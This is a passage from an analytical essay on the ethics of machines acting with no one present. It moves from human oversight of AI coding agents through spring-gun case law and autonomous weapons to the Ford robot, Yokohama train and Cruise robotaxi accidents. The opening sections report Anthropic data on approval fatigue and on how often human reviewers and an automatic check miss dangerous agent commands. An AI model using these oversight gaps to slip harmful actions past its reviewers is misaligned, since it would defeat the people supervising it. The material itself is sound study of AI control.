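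These figures may mean, as Anthropic thinks, that users now supervise by watching for moments when they need to step in instead of approving every step. The reasons for interrupting only modestly support this interpretation. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who corrects a misunderstanding is clearly paying attention, but might still miss a command that deletes the wrong database.

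The study also covered other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models. About 73% of their tool calls, the individual actions an agent takes, appeared to have a human involved in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the work later. Even if the figures are right, being involved in some way is a much looser standard than being effectively present.

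A later experiment tested how well people catch danger when they do review each command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline resembles the one in Mackworth's clock experiment, although these testers had other work to do besides watching for a signal.

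The result should be treated with some caution because Anthropic published it to justify replacing the approval requests with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake. But data from real use support the result. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of requests for individual actions, though most of those were probably harmless. They rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that people scrutinise a few large decisions more closely than many small ones. About a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off.

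Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them behave safely, and calls this problem "approval fatigue". The programmer Willison (2026) agrees in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and also points out that the automatic check missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Claude Code's subscription plans have used the automatic check by default. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Some engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, leave research agents running overnight and review the results in the morning, so nobody needs to be present while the agents work.

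### Whether a nominal supervisor is worth keeping

This evidence supports an objection to the main argument. If the person at the controls is often distracted, confused or clicking without reading, removing that person makes little difference. The operator in Tempe did not save the pedestrian, and the outcome would have been no worse with nobody in the driver's seat. On this view, people lose less when a machine runs by itself than the argument about absence implies.

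One reply is that some chance of prevention is better than none. The 143 testers who refused the dangerous command would have prevented real damage if the command had been real. The value of that chance depends on what other safeguards there are. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the human testers caught only six of those, or about 5%. They added very little protection beyond the check, though they would have been the only protection without it.

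A better reply is that the job made poor supervision likely. Someone who steers a car has to look at the road to stay in lane. Once a machine does the steering, looking at the road becomes a separate, dull task. The NTSB described the Tempe operator's long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber had made such distraction more likely about five months before the crash, when it removed the second operator from its test cars and left the remaining one to enter notes on a tablet as well as watch the road. Supervisors could have checked the cameras that faced the operators but rarely did.

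The fair comparison for an autonomous system is a person who is actively running the machine. A passive monitor's poor performance is weak evidence that the operator was of little use, because the deployer put the operator in that passive role. Supervision can also be improved. After the crash, Uber put two people back in each test car and installed a camera system that sends an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

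Poor supervision can be worse than none. At Three Mile Island and at Knight Capital, people who misunderstood a fault made it worse. A nominal supervisor can also do harm simply by giving designers an excuse to leave out other protection. In Tempe, Uber held back the car's braking partly because it expected the operator to take over. Its engineers would have had much less reason to build in that delay if they had assumed that nobody was watching.

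The second step of the argument therefore holds for people who are effectively present, but much less reliably for people who are merely nearby or on duty. Replacing an alert driver with an autonomous system removes a real chance of preventing harm, while removing a supervisor who stopped watching long ago removes very little. In the second case, the moral risk began when the supervisor stopped watching, and the deployer should have had to justify running the machine unattended from that point.

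### The moral crumple zone

A supervisor in name only may prevent nothing and still take the blame. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash and absorbs force that would otherwise reach the driver. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for an accident with an automated system over which they had only limited control. Unlike a car's crumple zone, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the people who designed and manage it, at the expense of the nearest operator.

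Elish finds this pattern in news coverage. Less than two weeks after Three Mile Island, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters, and designers had given the operators no direct reading of the water level, but these facts got less attention. After Flight 447 crashed, American reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that ice could block the sensors and had begun to replace them. Aviation law encourages this focus, since a federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying is automated.

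Blame does not always fall on the operator. The public learned of the Therac-25 overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer's software. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has worked out the causes.

The Tempe crash only partly fits the pattern, because the operator had more control than the people Elish's definition describes. The NTSB found that she could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe if she had been watching, so some of the blame was hers. In an interview soon after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. Blaming her was misplaced to the extent that it drew attention away from Uber, whose weak oversight and poor assessment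 of risks the NTSB listed as contributing causes.

We can use the five conditions to judge how much blame a supervisor deserves. An employer who puts somebody in charge of a machine should be able to show that this person could see the danger, understand it and stop it in time, and had permission to stop it. If the employer can't show this, the supervisor served mainly to take the blame when something went wrong.

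## Force used in the owner's absence: spring guns and autonomous weapons

Unlike Uber and Knight Capital, a person who sets a spring gun wants his machine to harm somebody. He sets it because he will be away or asleep when an intruder comes. Since at least 1820, courts have had to decide whether his absence makes the shooting worse, and their decisions contain the oldest developed version of the argument about absence.

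### From English woods to an Iowa farmhouse

English landowners used to set spring guns in their woods against poachers. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), a trespasser who knew that a wood contained spring guns accidentally stepped on a wire, and the gun shot him. The court held that he could not sue because he had known of the danger. According to Justice Burke's opinion in *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a California case, the decision caused such protest that Parliament overturned it seven years later.

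The statute of 1827 made it a misdemeanour to set a spring gun with intent to inflict grievous bodily harm. Parliament kept an exception for a gun set inside a dwelling house to protect it between sunset and sunrise, when the household is usually in bed. *Spring Guns*, a section of a treatise on criminal law, notes that owners often placed the guns in occupied homes to stop an intruder while they slept. A sleeping owner is in the building but cannot supervise the gun, so it is as unattended as one in a wood. However, a burglar in the house may endanger the people upstairs, while a poacher threatens only game.

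In the United States, the best-known case is *Katko v. Briney* (Iowa, 1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that thieves kept breaking into. They boarded it up, posted no-trespassing signs and finally tied a shotgun to a bed, with a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. They first aimed it at stomach height and then, at Bertha's suggestion, lowered it to the legs. Marvin Katko, who had come for old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost part of his leg to the blast. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award. Lowering the barrel was merciful, but the Brineys made that decision about intruders in general, and nobody was there to decide whether to shoot Katko.

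### The pistol in the garage

Don Ceballos lived alone above a garage in San Anselmo, California. He kept about $2,500 worth of property in the garage and sometimes slept there. In March 1970 somebody stole tools from his home, and on 12 May he found the garage lock bent and pry marks on one of the doors. The next day he mounted a loaded .22 calibre pistol inside, aimed it at the centre of the doors and wired it to one of them, so that opening the door several inches would fire it.

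Two boys, Stephen, 16, and Robert, 15, had damaged the lock. They came back on the afternoon of 15 May, while Ceballos was out. Neither had a gun or a knife. They looked through the windows and saw nobody. Stephen forced off the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door outwards, and a bullet from the pistol hit him in the face.

Stephen testified that he meant to go in for musical equipment he could sell because he owed a friend money, though he had not definitely decided to steal anything. Ceballos testified that he was afraid of coming home one night to find a desperate thief inside. Shortly after the shooting, he had told the police that he didn't have much and wanted to protect what he did have.

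A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the trial court put him on probation. He appealed, arguing that he could lawfully have shot Stephen to stop a burglary if he had been there, so he was entitled to do the same thing indirectly. The Supreme Court of California unanimously rejected this defence, and only some of its reasons concerned his absence.

One reason was that Ceballos could not lawfully have shot Stephen even if he had been present. The court read California law as allowing deadly force to prevent a felony only if the crime threatened death or serious injury. Burglary did not automatically qualify, because the offence had broadened to include walking into a shop by day to steal. The boys had broken into an empty building and put nobody in danger.

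Burke also reasoned that when the person using force is present, there is always a chance he will realise that deadly force is unnecessary, but deadly mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". A child, a firefighter or a police officer could have opened the same door.

The law generally protects a person who shoots an apparent attacker in the reasonable but mistaken belief that his life is at risk. Following the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, the court refused to extend this protection to the user of a device, so an absent owner bears the risk of such a mistake. The user is protected only if the intruder was in fact dangerous, because an owner on the spot might have seen that he was harmless.

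### Two principles about acting through a device

Ceballos's defence relied on the principle that a person may do through a device whatever he could rightly do in person, which we can call the *delegation principle*. Many American courts had accepted a version of it, usually in the words "were he present". According to *Spring Guns*, advocates of the devices called the gun the owner's "agent" and argued that if the law permits deadly force, the means should not matter. They also had a practical point, since a gun that fires before any confrontation may protect an elderly or infirm householder who could not protect himself.

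The remark about mercy and discretion expresses an *absence principle*, which holds that using force through a device with nobody present adds a separate wrong because it removes the chance that somebody would see that the force is unnecessary. This is close to the fifth step of the main argument, under which a deployer must justify removing that chance.

The words "were he present" are misleading if taken literally. If Ceballos had been standing in the garage when the door opened, the boys could have attacked him, and force that was unnecessary in an empty garage might have become necessary. Burke points out that the phrase is only a roundabout way of stating the delegation principle and does not suppose that the owner is actually there. An empty garage has no occupant who might hold fire or whose life might justify firing. A device that guards an unoccupied building can protect only property,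 whether it is a spring gun in a garage or an armed robot patrolling an empty warehouse.

An owner's presence does not guarantee restraint. In *Nakashima v. Takase*, an earlier Californian case that Ceballos cited, a café owner who suspected a burglary returned after dark, hid where nobody could see or hear him, and shot an intruder dead. The intruder, like Stephen, got no warning, and the court called the killing justifiable. This is consistent with the absence principle, which holds only that a person may relent while a spring gun cannot. But it means the owner's absence leaves an intruder little worse off if the owner would have fired anyway.

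### Luck, and an economic argument for the gun

Suppose two neighbours set identical spring guns in identical garages and go on holiday. A murderer opens one door, and a child looking for a ball opens the other. Under the "were he present" rule, one neighbour is innocent and the other has committed a serious crime, although both made the same decision on the same evidence. The Californian court refused to apply the rule in criminal cases partly for this reason. It quoted the objection, from a commentary on the Model Penal Code (a set of model criminal laws for American states), that under such a rule "liability depends upon fortuitous results".

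The objection matters for anyone who leaves a machine to act alone, because they need to know whether they may set it going before they can know who will turn up. A usable standard therefore has to concern risks they can estimate: who is likely to open the door, what the device will do to them, and whether a better lock would work as well.

Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a judge, analysed the use of deadly force to protect property in terms of risks and costs in *Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest* (1971). He discussed *Bird v. Holbrook*, an English case about a man who put a spring gun in a walled garden to protect his tulips and posted no warning. The gun badly wounded a youth who had climbed in to fetch a neighbour's peahen. Posner considered growing tulips and keeping birds both legitimate, and thought a good rule would allow for both at the lowest total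 cost. He rejected blanket rules for or against deadly force, and wanted courts to weigh the value of the property, the cost of guarding it in other ways and the danger to innocent people.

This approach treats a person's presence as something that costs money. A night watchman costs more than a gun, so requiring one may leave some owners without protection. But the gun's expected harm can easily exceed its benefit. Suppose a trap gun is certain to save $2,500 worth of property and has one chance in a thousand of killing an innocent visitor. It breaks even only if a life is worth no more than $2.5 million, even before counting injuries or the lives of unarmed thieves. A hidden gun is also a poor deterrent, since a burglar who doesn't know about it has no reason to stay away.

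One could therefore use Posner's method to condemn most spring guns without appealing to mercy. The method still differs from the approach of the California court, which gave human life priority over property instead of putting a price on both.

### A spring gun that never makes a mistake

Spring guns so often harm people without justification that they are a poor test of whether the owner's absence itself matters. A better test is a hypothetical gun that fires only when its owner would be justified in firing. It never shoots a child, a firefighter or a drunken neighbour at the wrong door. It also uses no more force than necessary, so it only warns or wounds when that would be enough. Such a gun would no longer be an automatic device, because it would select a response to suit each situation.

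On the delegation principle, the owner may switch the gun on and leave. Much of the case against him no longer applies, because the gun never uses unnecessary force. Luck also matters less, because although two neighbours with such guns might get different visitors, neither gun would shoot anyone its owner had no right to shoot.

Even a gun that fired only when justified could not show mercy. A person entitled to shoot may choose not to, and some do. George Orwell described an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who ran along a trench in full view, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, although the man was a legitimate target. If such guns replaced everyone who might act as Orwell did, more people would die, even though every shooting would be justified.

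It is doubtful whether this loss wrongs anyone. If an attacker has no right not to be shot, it is hard to see how he could have a right to face someone who might relent. One reply is that anyone who decides to kill a person should attend to that particular person, whereas the gun's owner decided before he knew who was coming. If this reply is sound, it also condemns much of the killing done by people at the controls, such as a pilot who bombs a building without seeing the people inside.

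The owner could also show some mercy in advance, for example by setting the gun to hold fire whenever an intruder turns to run. That would narrow the difference, but it would still be a policy for a type of intruder, like the lowered barrel in the Brineys' farmhouse.

Most of the absence principle therefore depends on how badly the device performs, and only a small part would apply to a flawless one. This supports a modest reading of the fifth step, on which the deployer has something to justify but can justify most of it by showing that the device is reliable enough. Since no gun is perfect, the owner must have good evidence about how his performs before he leaves it switched on.

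### Retaliation that nobody can call off

Some philosophers have imagined devices that are useful because nobody can intervene. A threat is more convincing if no one can talk the owner out of carrying it out. Alexander (1980), in *The Doomsday Machine*, used such a device to question whether punishment must be proportionate to the crime.

Many people think a homeowner may surround a house with a treacherous moat or a spiked wall, even though a thief might die trying to cross it to steal a television. The thief has fair warning and can stay out. If a machine detected and killed thieves automatically, everyone knew about it, and nobody could turn it off, thieves would also have fair warning and could avoid the danger by not stealing. If the moat is acceptable, it is hard to explain why the machine is not, although death is far out of proportion to theft.

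Nino (1986), a legal philosopher who debated proportionality with Alexander, focused on who causes the harm. He used a criterion from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, which traces a result back no further than the last voluntary act before it. If somebody tries to punch me and I wound him with a knife, the last voluntary act is mine, so I cause the injury. If a thief is killed by a hazard he sets off while trying to steal something, the last voluntary act is his, so he causes his own death.

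On this account, an absent owner is less responsible than a present one, which is almost the opposite of the decision in *Ceballos*. The account is a poor fit for hidden guns. Stephen chose to open the door, but he did not choose to face a pistol, because he didn't know it was there. A firefighter who opened the same door would also have performed the last voluntary act, and it would be absurd to treat his death as his own doing. The criterion also doesn't address failures to prevent a death, since a victim can cause a death that somebody else could have stopped.

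Farrell, in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, finds it far from obvious how warning a person that we will harm her could justify doing so when she ignores the warning. A robber who demands "your money or your life" also gives a clear warning.

A threat can also be permissible when carrying it out would ordinarily be wrong. Finkelstein's *Threats and Preemptive Practices* gives the example of a military commander who threatens an enemy with disproportionate retaliation. If the threat fails, the commander can still decide not to retaliate. Someone who switches on an unstoppable machine gives up that option and so does more than threaten. Permission to threaten is therefore not enough to justify switching it on.

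In *Fire and Forget*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2021) disagrees with the delegation principle, which allows a device to do only what its owner could rightly do. He suggests that it can be right to arrange for a machine to do things that one could not rightly do oneself, because the threat may prevent something terrible. He adds that if the threatened harm would itself be unlawful, as with some nuclear retaliation, the threat must be extremely unlikely to have to be carried out, and the weapon must be extremely unlikely to go off by accident or through misuse.

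Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, used automatic devices to explain why punishment is permissible at all. He argued that threats of punishment rest on the right of self-protection. He imagined machines that would detect crimes and punish the offenders with no further human decision. People would switch them on before any crime, purely to protect themselves. If they had the right to do that, the punishments that followed would need no separate justification. He also argued that punishment by judges and jailers is not relevantly different from punishment by such machines.

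*Quinn on punishment and using persons as means* (Otsuka, 1996) reports that Quinn denied that the right of self-protection could justify punishing an aggressor solely to deter other people, because that would wrongly use the aggressor as a means. Otsuka disputes Quinn's view.

If Quinn is right that human and automatic punishment are equivalent, the absence of a person at the moment of punishment adds no wrong. But the comparison works only if the machines punish the right people and recognise every valid excuse. A judge can consider an excuse that no legislator foresaw, for example, that a hiker broke into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Quinn's machines would have to be about as good as the perfect spring gun, and the example supports the same modest conclusion.

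### Land mines and the passage of time

A land mine is in effect a buried spring gun. A farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier can, and it can stay armed for decades after the soldiers who laid it have left.

MacIntosh argues that armies go wrong by laying mines without a plan to deactivate them, when anyone can predict that this will be necessary once the fighting ends. He denies that the problem is that no person is involved when a mine goes off. He would accept mines that decayed into something harmless, or that an army had arranged to disarm and collect.

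International law partly reflects his view. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Under its protocol on mines, amended in 1996, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If soldiers lay anti-personnel mines without a self-destruct mechanism, they must mark and fence the area, and military personnel must monitor it. So the protocol requires either a limit on how long a mine stays dangerous or people to keep watch over it.

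The Ottawa Convention of 1997 goes further and bans anti-personnel mines for its member states, although Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left. It defines these mines as ones set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A mine that a soldier detonates by command falls outside the ban, even if it contains the same explosive. The soldier can see who is coming and decide not to detonate it, so the treaty makes almost the same distinction as the absence principle.

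### Weapons that select their own targets

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons defines them as systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon can be autonomous under it even when somebody is effectively present.

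A UN expert group uses a similar description in its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft it updated during its discussions. The draft refers to weapons combined with other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, the operator can make those decisions.

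An autonomous weapon can be much more discriminating than a mine, since its sensors may be able to distinguish a tank from a tractor. But it can also make mistakes in places a mine would never reach, where, as in Wood and Rebera's example, there may be no one to halt the attack. If the weapon is opaque, its users cannot set limits beforehand to prevent errors they do not know about.

Wood and Rebera raise another problem that better recognition would not solve. A weapon could correctly identify an enemy combatant whom the law allows it to attack, but miss something that makes it doubtful whether anybody should attack him, as with Orwell's soldier with the falling trousers. They still argue that people of good character and trained judgement can deploy opaque systems responsibly if they know enough about how the systems work. On that view, whoever launches the weapon must exercise much of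 the discretion that a soldier would use at the moment of attack.

MacIntosh challenges the assumption that a last human check is always worth having. He is replying to the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, who argues that the moment before a weapon kills is the last chance to reconsider, and that leaving a human out of it abdicates responsibility. MacIntosh lists more than a dozen kinds of case in which he thinks removing the person could be right, including these:

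- a commander may understand the situation best at launch, and expect confusion or temptation to cloud any later decision;
- a radio link that allows a commander to recall a weapon may also allow an enemy to hack it;
- a ship's defences may be too slow if they wait for a person to approve each shot;
- a soldier who does a necessary killing may suffer lasting psychological harm, which using a machine could prevent.

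He also points out that nobody can reconsider a shot just before the bullet hits, so if every weapon needed a human check at the point of impact, no one could fire a gun. For these reasons he would replace the popular demand for "meaningful human control" with one for "meaningful moral control", meaning that the right thing should happen, whoever or whatever brings it about.

The example of the bullet shows that the absence principle cannot reasonably require a chance of recall right up to the moment of harm. MacIntosh concludes that a weapon that strikes within seconds of the decision to use it differs only in degree from one that strikes years later. But the degree matters a great deal. Suppose that in each hour there is a 1% chance of an event that would lead a decent commander to call off the attack. During a bullet's one-second flight, the chance is about three in a million, which a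 commander can reasonably ignore. It rises to about 21% over a day, and over a week it is more than 80%, which is too high to reasonably ignore.

MacIntosh's defence assumes that the person who activates the weapon is rational, has morally acceptable goals and uses the best information available. He accepts that a person can be obliged to reconsider if the facts turn out differently, for instance if many more people will die than the commander predicted, and that a fire-and-forget weapon is wrong if it inflicts a harm that proper reconsideration would have ruled out. So the dispute is largely about how well people can judge at launch whether they will later have reason to change their minds.

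In an earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), MacIntosh compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle or a police officer on patrol. In each case, someone delegates a task to an agent they do not then directly control. Defenders of spring guns made much the same comparison when they called the gun the owner's agent, and it has the same weakness. A general may be far from the battle, but the soldier is there and can hold fire when a child appears in a doorway. A general who sends a robot instead may leave nobody there who can stop a mistake. MacIntosh could answer that a good enough robot would need no such person, but then his argument, like the case for the perfect spring gun, depends on evidence that the robot is good enough.

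### The UN talks in late 2026

Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people. Such use is hard to confirm because public information does not always show how far a person was involved in an attack.

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. The UN expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks at a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). The report set out elements for a possible agreement but left open whether that agreement should be legally binding.

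In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked the convention's review conference that November for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. On 21 November, the conference in Geneva instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention requires consensus among its 128 member states, so a few opponents can block a treaty that most members want.

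Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

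The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Better engineering could make a weapon's effects predictable, but the proposal would still prohibit a weapon that directly targets people, even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

Anews notes that existing humanitarian law applies until states agree on new rules. The parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. If nobody can recall a weapon after launch, its users have to meet those duties before they launch it.

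## Accidents that nobody is there to notice or stop

Few people who leave a machine running want it to hurt anybody. When an unattended train or delivery robot injures someone, it is usually an accident, and the injured person may be the first to know that something has gone wrong.

A person at the scene can notice a danger before an accident, stop the machine during it, and give first aid or call an ambulance afterwards. The main argument covers only the first two. The loss of help afterwards is another drawback of having nobody present, because a machine that has knocked somebody down can rarely do much for them.

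To judge how much harm an operator's absence caused in a particular accident, we have to ask what an attentive person would probably have done. Records can't establish that for certain, but they often show how long the danger lasted, what a person could have seen, and whether there was any way to stop the machine.

### A factory robot in Michigan

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, died on 25 January 1979 when a robot hit him. His was the first recorded death caused by a robot. The robot was part of a five-storey system that stored castings on shelves and fetched them when the plant needed them.

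Accounts differ on why Williams was among the shelves. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the robot was working too slowly, and he was taking a part from a storage bin himself when the robot's arm struck his head and killed him instantly. IBTimes UK's *A One-Ton Ford Robot Crushed a Man then Kept Working Over Him* says he went up to check the stock by hand after the robot produced conflicting figures. Either way, he was inside the robot's working area while it was running. The robot reportedly kept working for about half an hour before anyone found his body.

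The robot probably had little freedom to choose its actions, so it was closer to an automatic device than to an autonomous system. This hardly affects the comparison, because a person's absence has the same effect on an accident whether or not the machine chooses its actions.

The best chance to save Williams was to switch the system off before he climbed in, which anyone in charge of it could have done. It is much less certain that an attendant would have done so. Williams was one of the system's three operators, and it stayed on even though the plant had people whose job was to run it. Since 1989, American workplace rules have generally required workers to cut a machine's power and lock the switch before they service it, which protects them without relying on an onlooker.

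Once the arm was moving towards him, an onlooker would have had to see it, realise that Williams had not, and shout or press a stop button, perhaps within a second or two. That might have worked, but nobody could count on it. Williams's family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near. A warning noise would have let Williams protect himself, which was probably more reliable than depending on a colleague to react in time. A jury took two and a half hours to decide against the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, and ordered it to pay the family $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum.

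If he died instantly, the half-hour delay made no difference to him. But a worker with a severed artery may bleed to death in minutes, so the same delay could easily be fatal. The robot could also have hit anyone who came to look for him.

### The train that left backwards

On the evening of 1 June 2019, a driverless train carrying 25 passengers left Shin-Sugita station, a terminus in Yokohama, in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The crash injured 17 passengers, 12 of them seriously, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021).

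The cause was a broken cable in one of the end cars. When live, this cable set the motors to run outbound, away from Shin-Sugita, and a second cable set them to run inbound. If neither cable was live, the motors kept the direction they had last used. The outbound cable had rubbed against a steel edge until its insulation wore through, and it broke during an outbound trip less than an hour before the crash. The train finished that trip normally because the motors kept running outbound, and it came back normally because the inbound cable still worked. When it turned round at Shin-Sugita, neither cable was live, so the motors ran inbound again, towards the buffer.

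Several safeguards should have caught this:

- The control system in the station checked the train's direction before departure, but the signal it checked came from different cables, which were intact and showed "outbound".
- The train had a device to detect backward movement, but the device needed a live direction cable to work, so the broken cable disabled it as well.
- Near the buffer was a stretch of track where a train that was moving too fast should brake automatically. The antenna that picked up the signal was in the car farthest from the buffer, and it was still 86 millimetres short of that stretch when the train crashed.

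People were also monitoring the train from a control room at the other end of the line. SoraNews24 (2019) reported that none of the three people monitoring it noticed it reversing until the collision set off the emergency stop. They had received no alarm before it left. The train crashed about eight seconds after it started moving, which left very little time to spot one train going the wrong way on a wall of screens.

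A driver could hardly have discovered the broken cable beforehand, because the train ran normally after it broke. Even the monthly inspection, eleven days earlier, had found the wiring in good condition.

Once the train began to move, however, a driver could very probably have prevented the crash. The train travelled 24.5 metres and reached 25 kilometres per hour. If it accelerated steadily, it took about five seconds to get halfway to the buffer. From there it could still have stopped in time by braking about as hard as it had accelerated, at roughly one metre per second squared, which is ordinary for a train. Most drivers would notice within five seconds that the train was moving backward, and braking a little too late would still have made the crash less severe. The Japan Transport Safety Board likewise expects the crew of a staffed train to detect backward running and make an emergency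 stop.

The device built to detect backward movement relied on the same cable whose failure caused the movement. A driver reacts far more slowly than a computer but can sense motion without a cable. This is a general reason to value a person on the spot, who can often notice a fault that also disables the machine's own sensors.

A second machine can sometimes provide the same independence. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that six other Japanese operators of driverless lines all compared several signals of a train's direction and kept the train still if the signals differed. The Yokohama system did not check whether the motors received the direction that the station had commanded. The train's manufacturer had combined a circuit based on the line's older trains with a motor controller designed for ordinary railways. Each had worked well in its original setting, but the manufacturer had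 not studied what would happen to the combination if the cable broke.

The 25 passengers on the train had no brake they could apply. One of them used the call button to tell the control room that the train had run backwards and that people were hurt.

Help then came fairly quickly. The control room asked for an ambulance at 20:17, two minutes after the crash, and station staff boarded the train at 20:18. The ambulance crew arrived at 20:30, and rescuers had brought out all the injured passengers by 20:56. A driver might have started helping a minute or two sooner, unless the crash had injured the driver too. The passengers were lucky that the crash happened at Shin-Sugita, one of only three stations on the line with staff. At most of the others, someone would have had to travel to the train first.

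Remote help can also go wrong. In October 2021 an earthquake derailed a driverless train on another Japanese line, in Tokyo. About ten minutes later a dispatcher switched the power back on to move the train to the nearest station by remote control. Current flowed to the ground, and sparks and smoke came from under the train. Staff beside the track could have seen that the train had derailed and told the dispatcher to leave the power off.

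### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Nobody was in the taxi, and nobody was supervising it continuously from elsewhere. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The safety engineer Philip Koopman combined the two into a timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

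| Seconds before or after the car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.9 before | The woman steps into the crosswalk. The car is accelerating towards it at about 5.5 miles per hour |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 miles per hour |
| 4.7 before | She stops in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 miles per hour |
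| 0.78 before | She lands in the car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| 0.25 before | The car starts to brake, at 19.1 miles per hour |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 after | The car stops |
| 1.83 after | The car moves off again |
| Within 5 after | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car, which is still moving |
| 8.8 after | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

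The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, and the car was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in that lane, but its map marked the edge of the lane in the wrong place. One of its cameras showed the woman's legs throughout. The car stopped the second time only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a mechanical problem. Otherwise the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

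Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the woman. It assumed that a driver who saw the Nissan strike her would take 2 to 3 seconds to react to something so unexpected at night, then another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. That adds up to 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, but only 2.9 were available.

The calculation counts the time available to react from the moment the Nissan hit her. But she had stopped in the middle of the road 1.8 seconds earlier, with cars approaching, and a driver who began to react then would have had 4.7 seconds. Koopman therefore thinks a safety driver might have begun to stop well before the impact. He also points out that the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian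 in a crosswalk to slow down.

The disagreement is mainly about when a careful driver would have begun to worry. Some drivers would have slowed down when they saw a woman stranded in the next lane, and others would have assumed that the Nissan would stop for her. An attentive driver might have prevented the first impact, but that is far from certain.

There is much stronger evidence that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. Exponent found that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating". Koopman agrees that a person in the car could have prevented it.

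Both sources may favour Cruise. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). Koopman adds that Cruise published Exponent's analysis with heavy redactions, and advises readers to assume that both documents present the company as favourably as possible. That makes the finding about the dragging more credible, because it went against the company that paid for it, but Exponent's more flattering conclusion about the first impact deserves some doubt.

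Someone driving the car would have kept it stopped. A safety driver only monitoring it would have had a harder task, because the car moved off almost as soon as it stopped. Unless their foot was already on the brake, they would have needed perhaps a second to react. But the car kept moving for about seven seconds, so even a slow reaction would have spared the woman much of the dragging.

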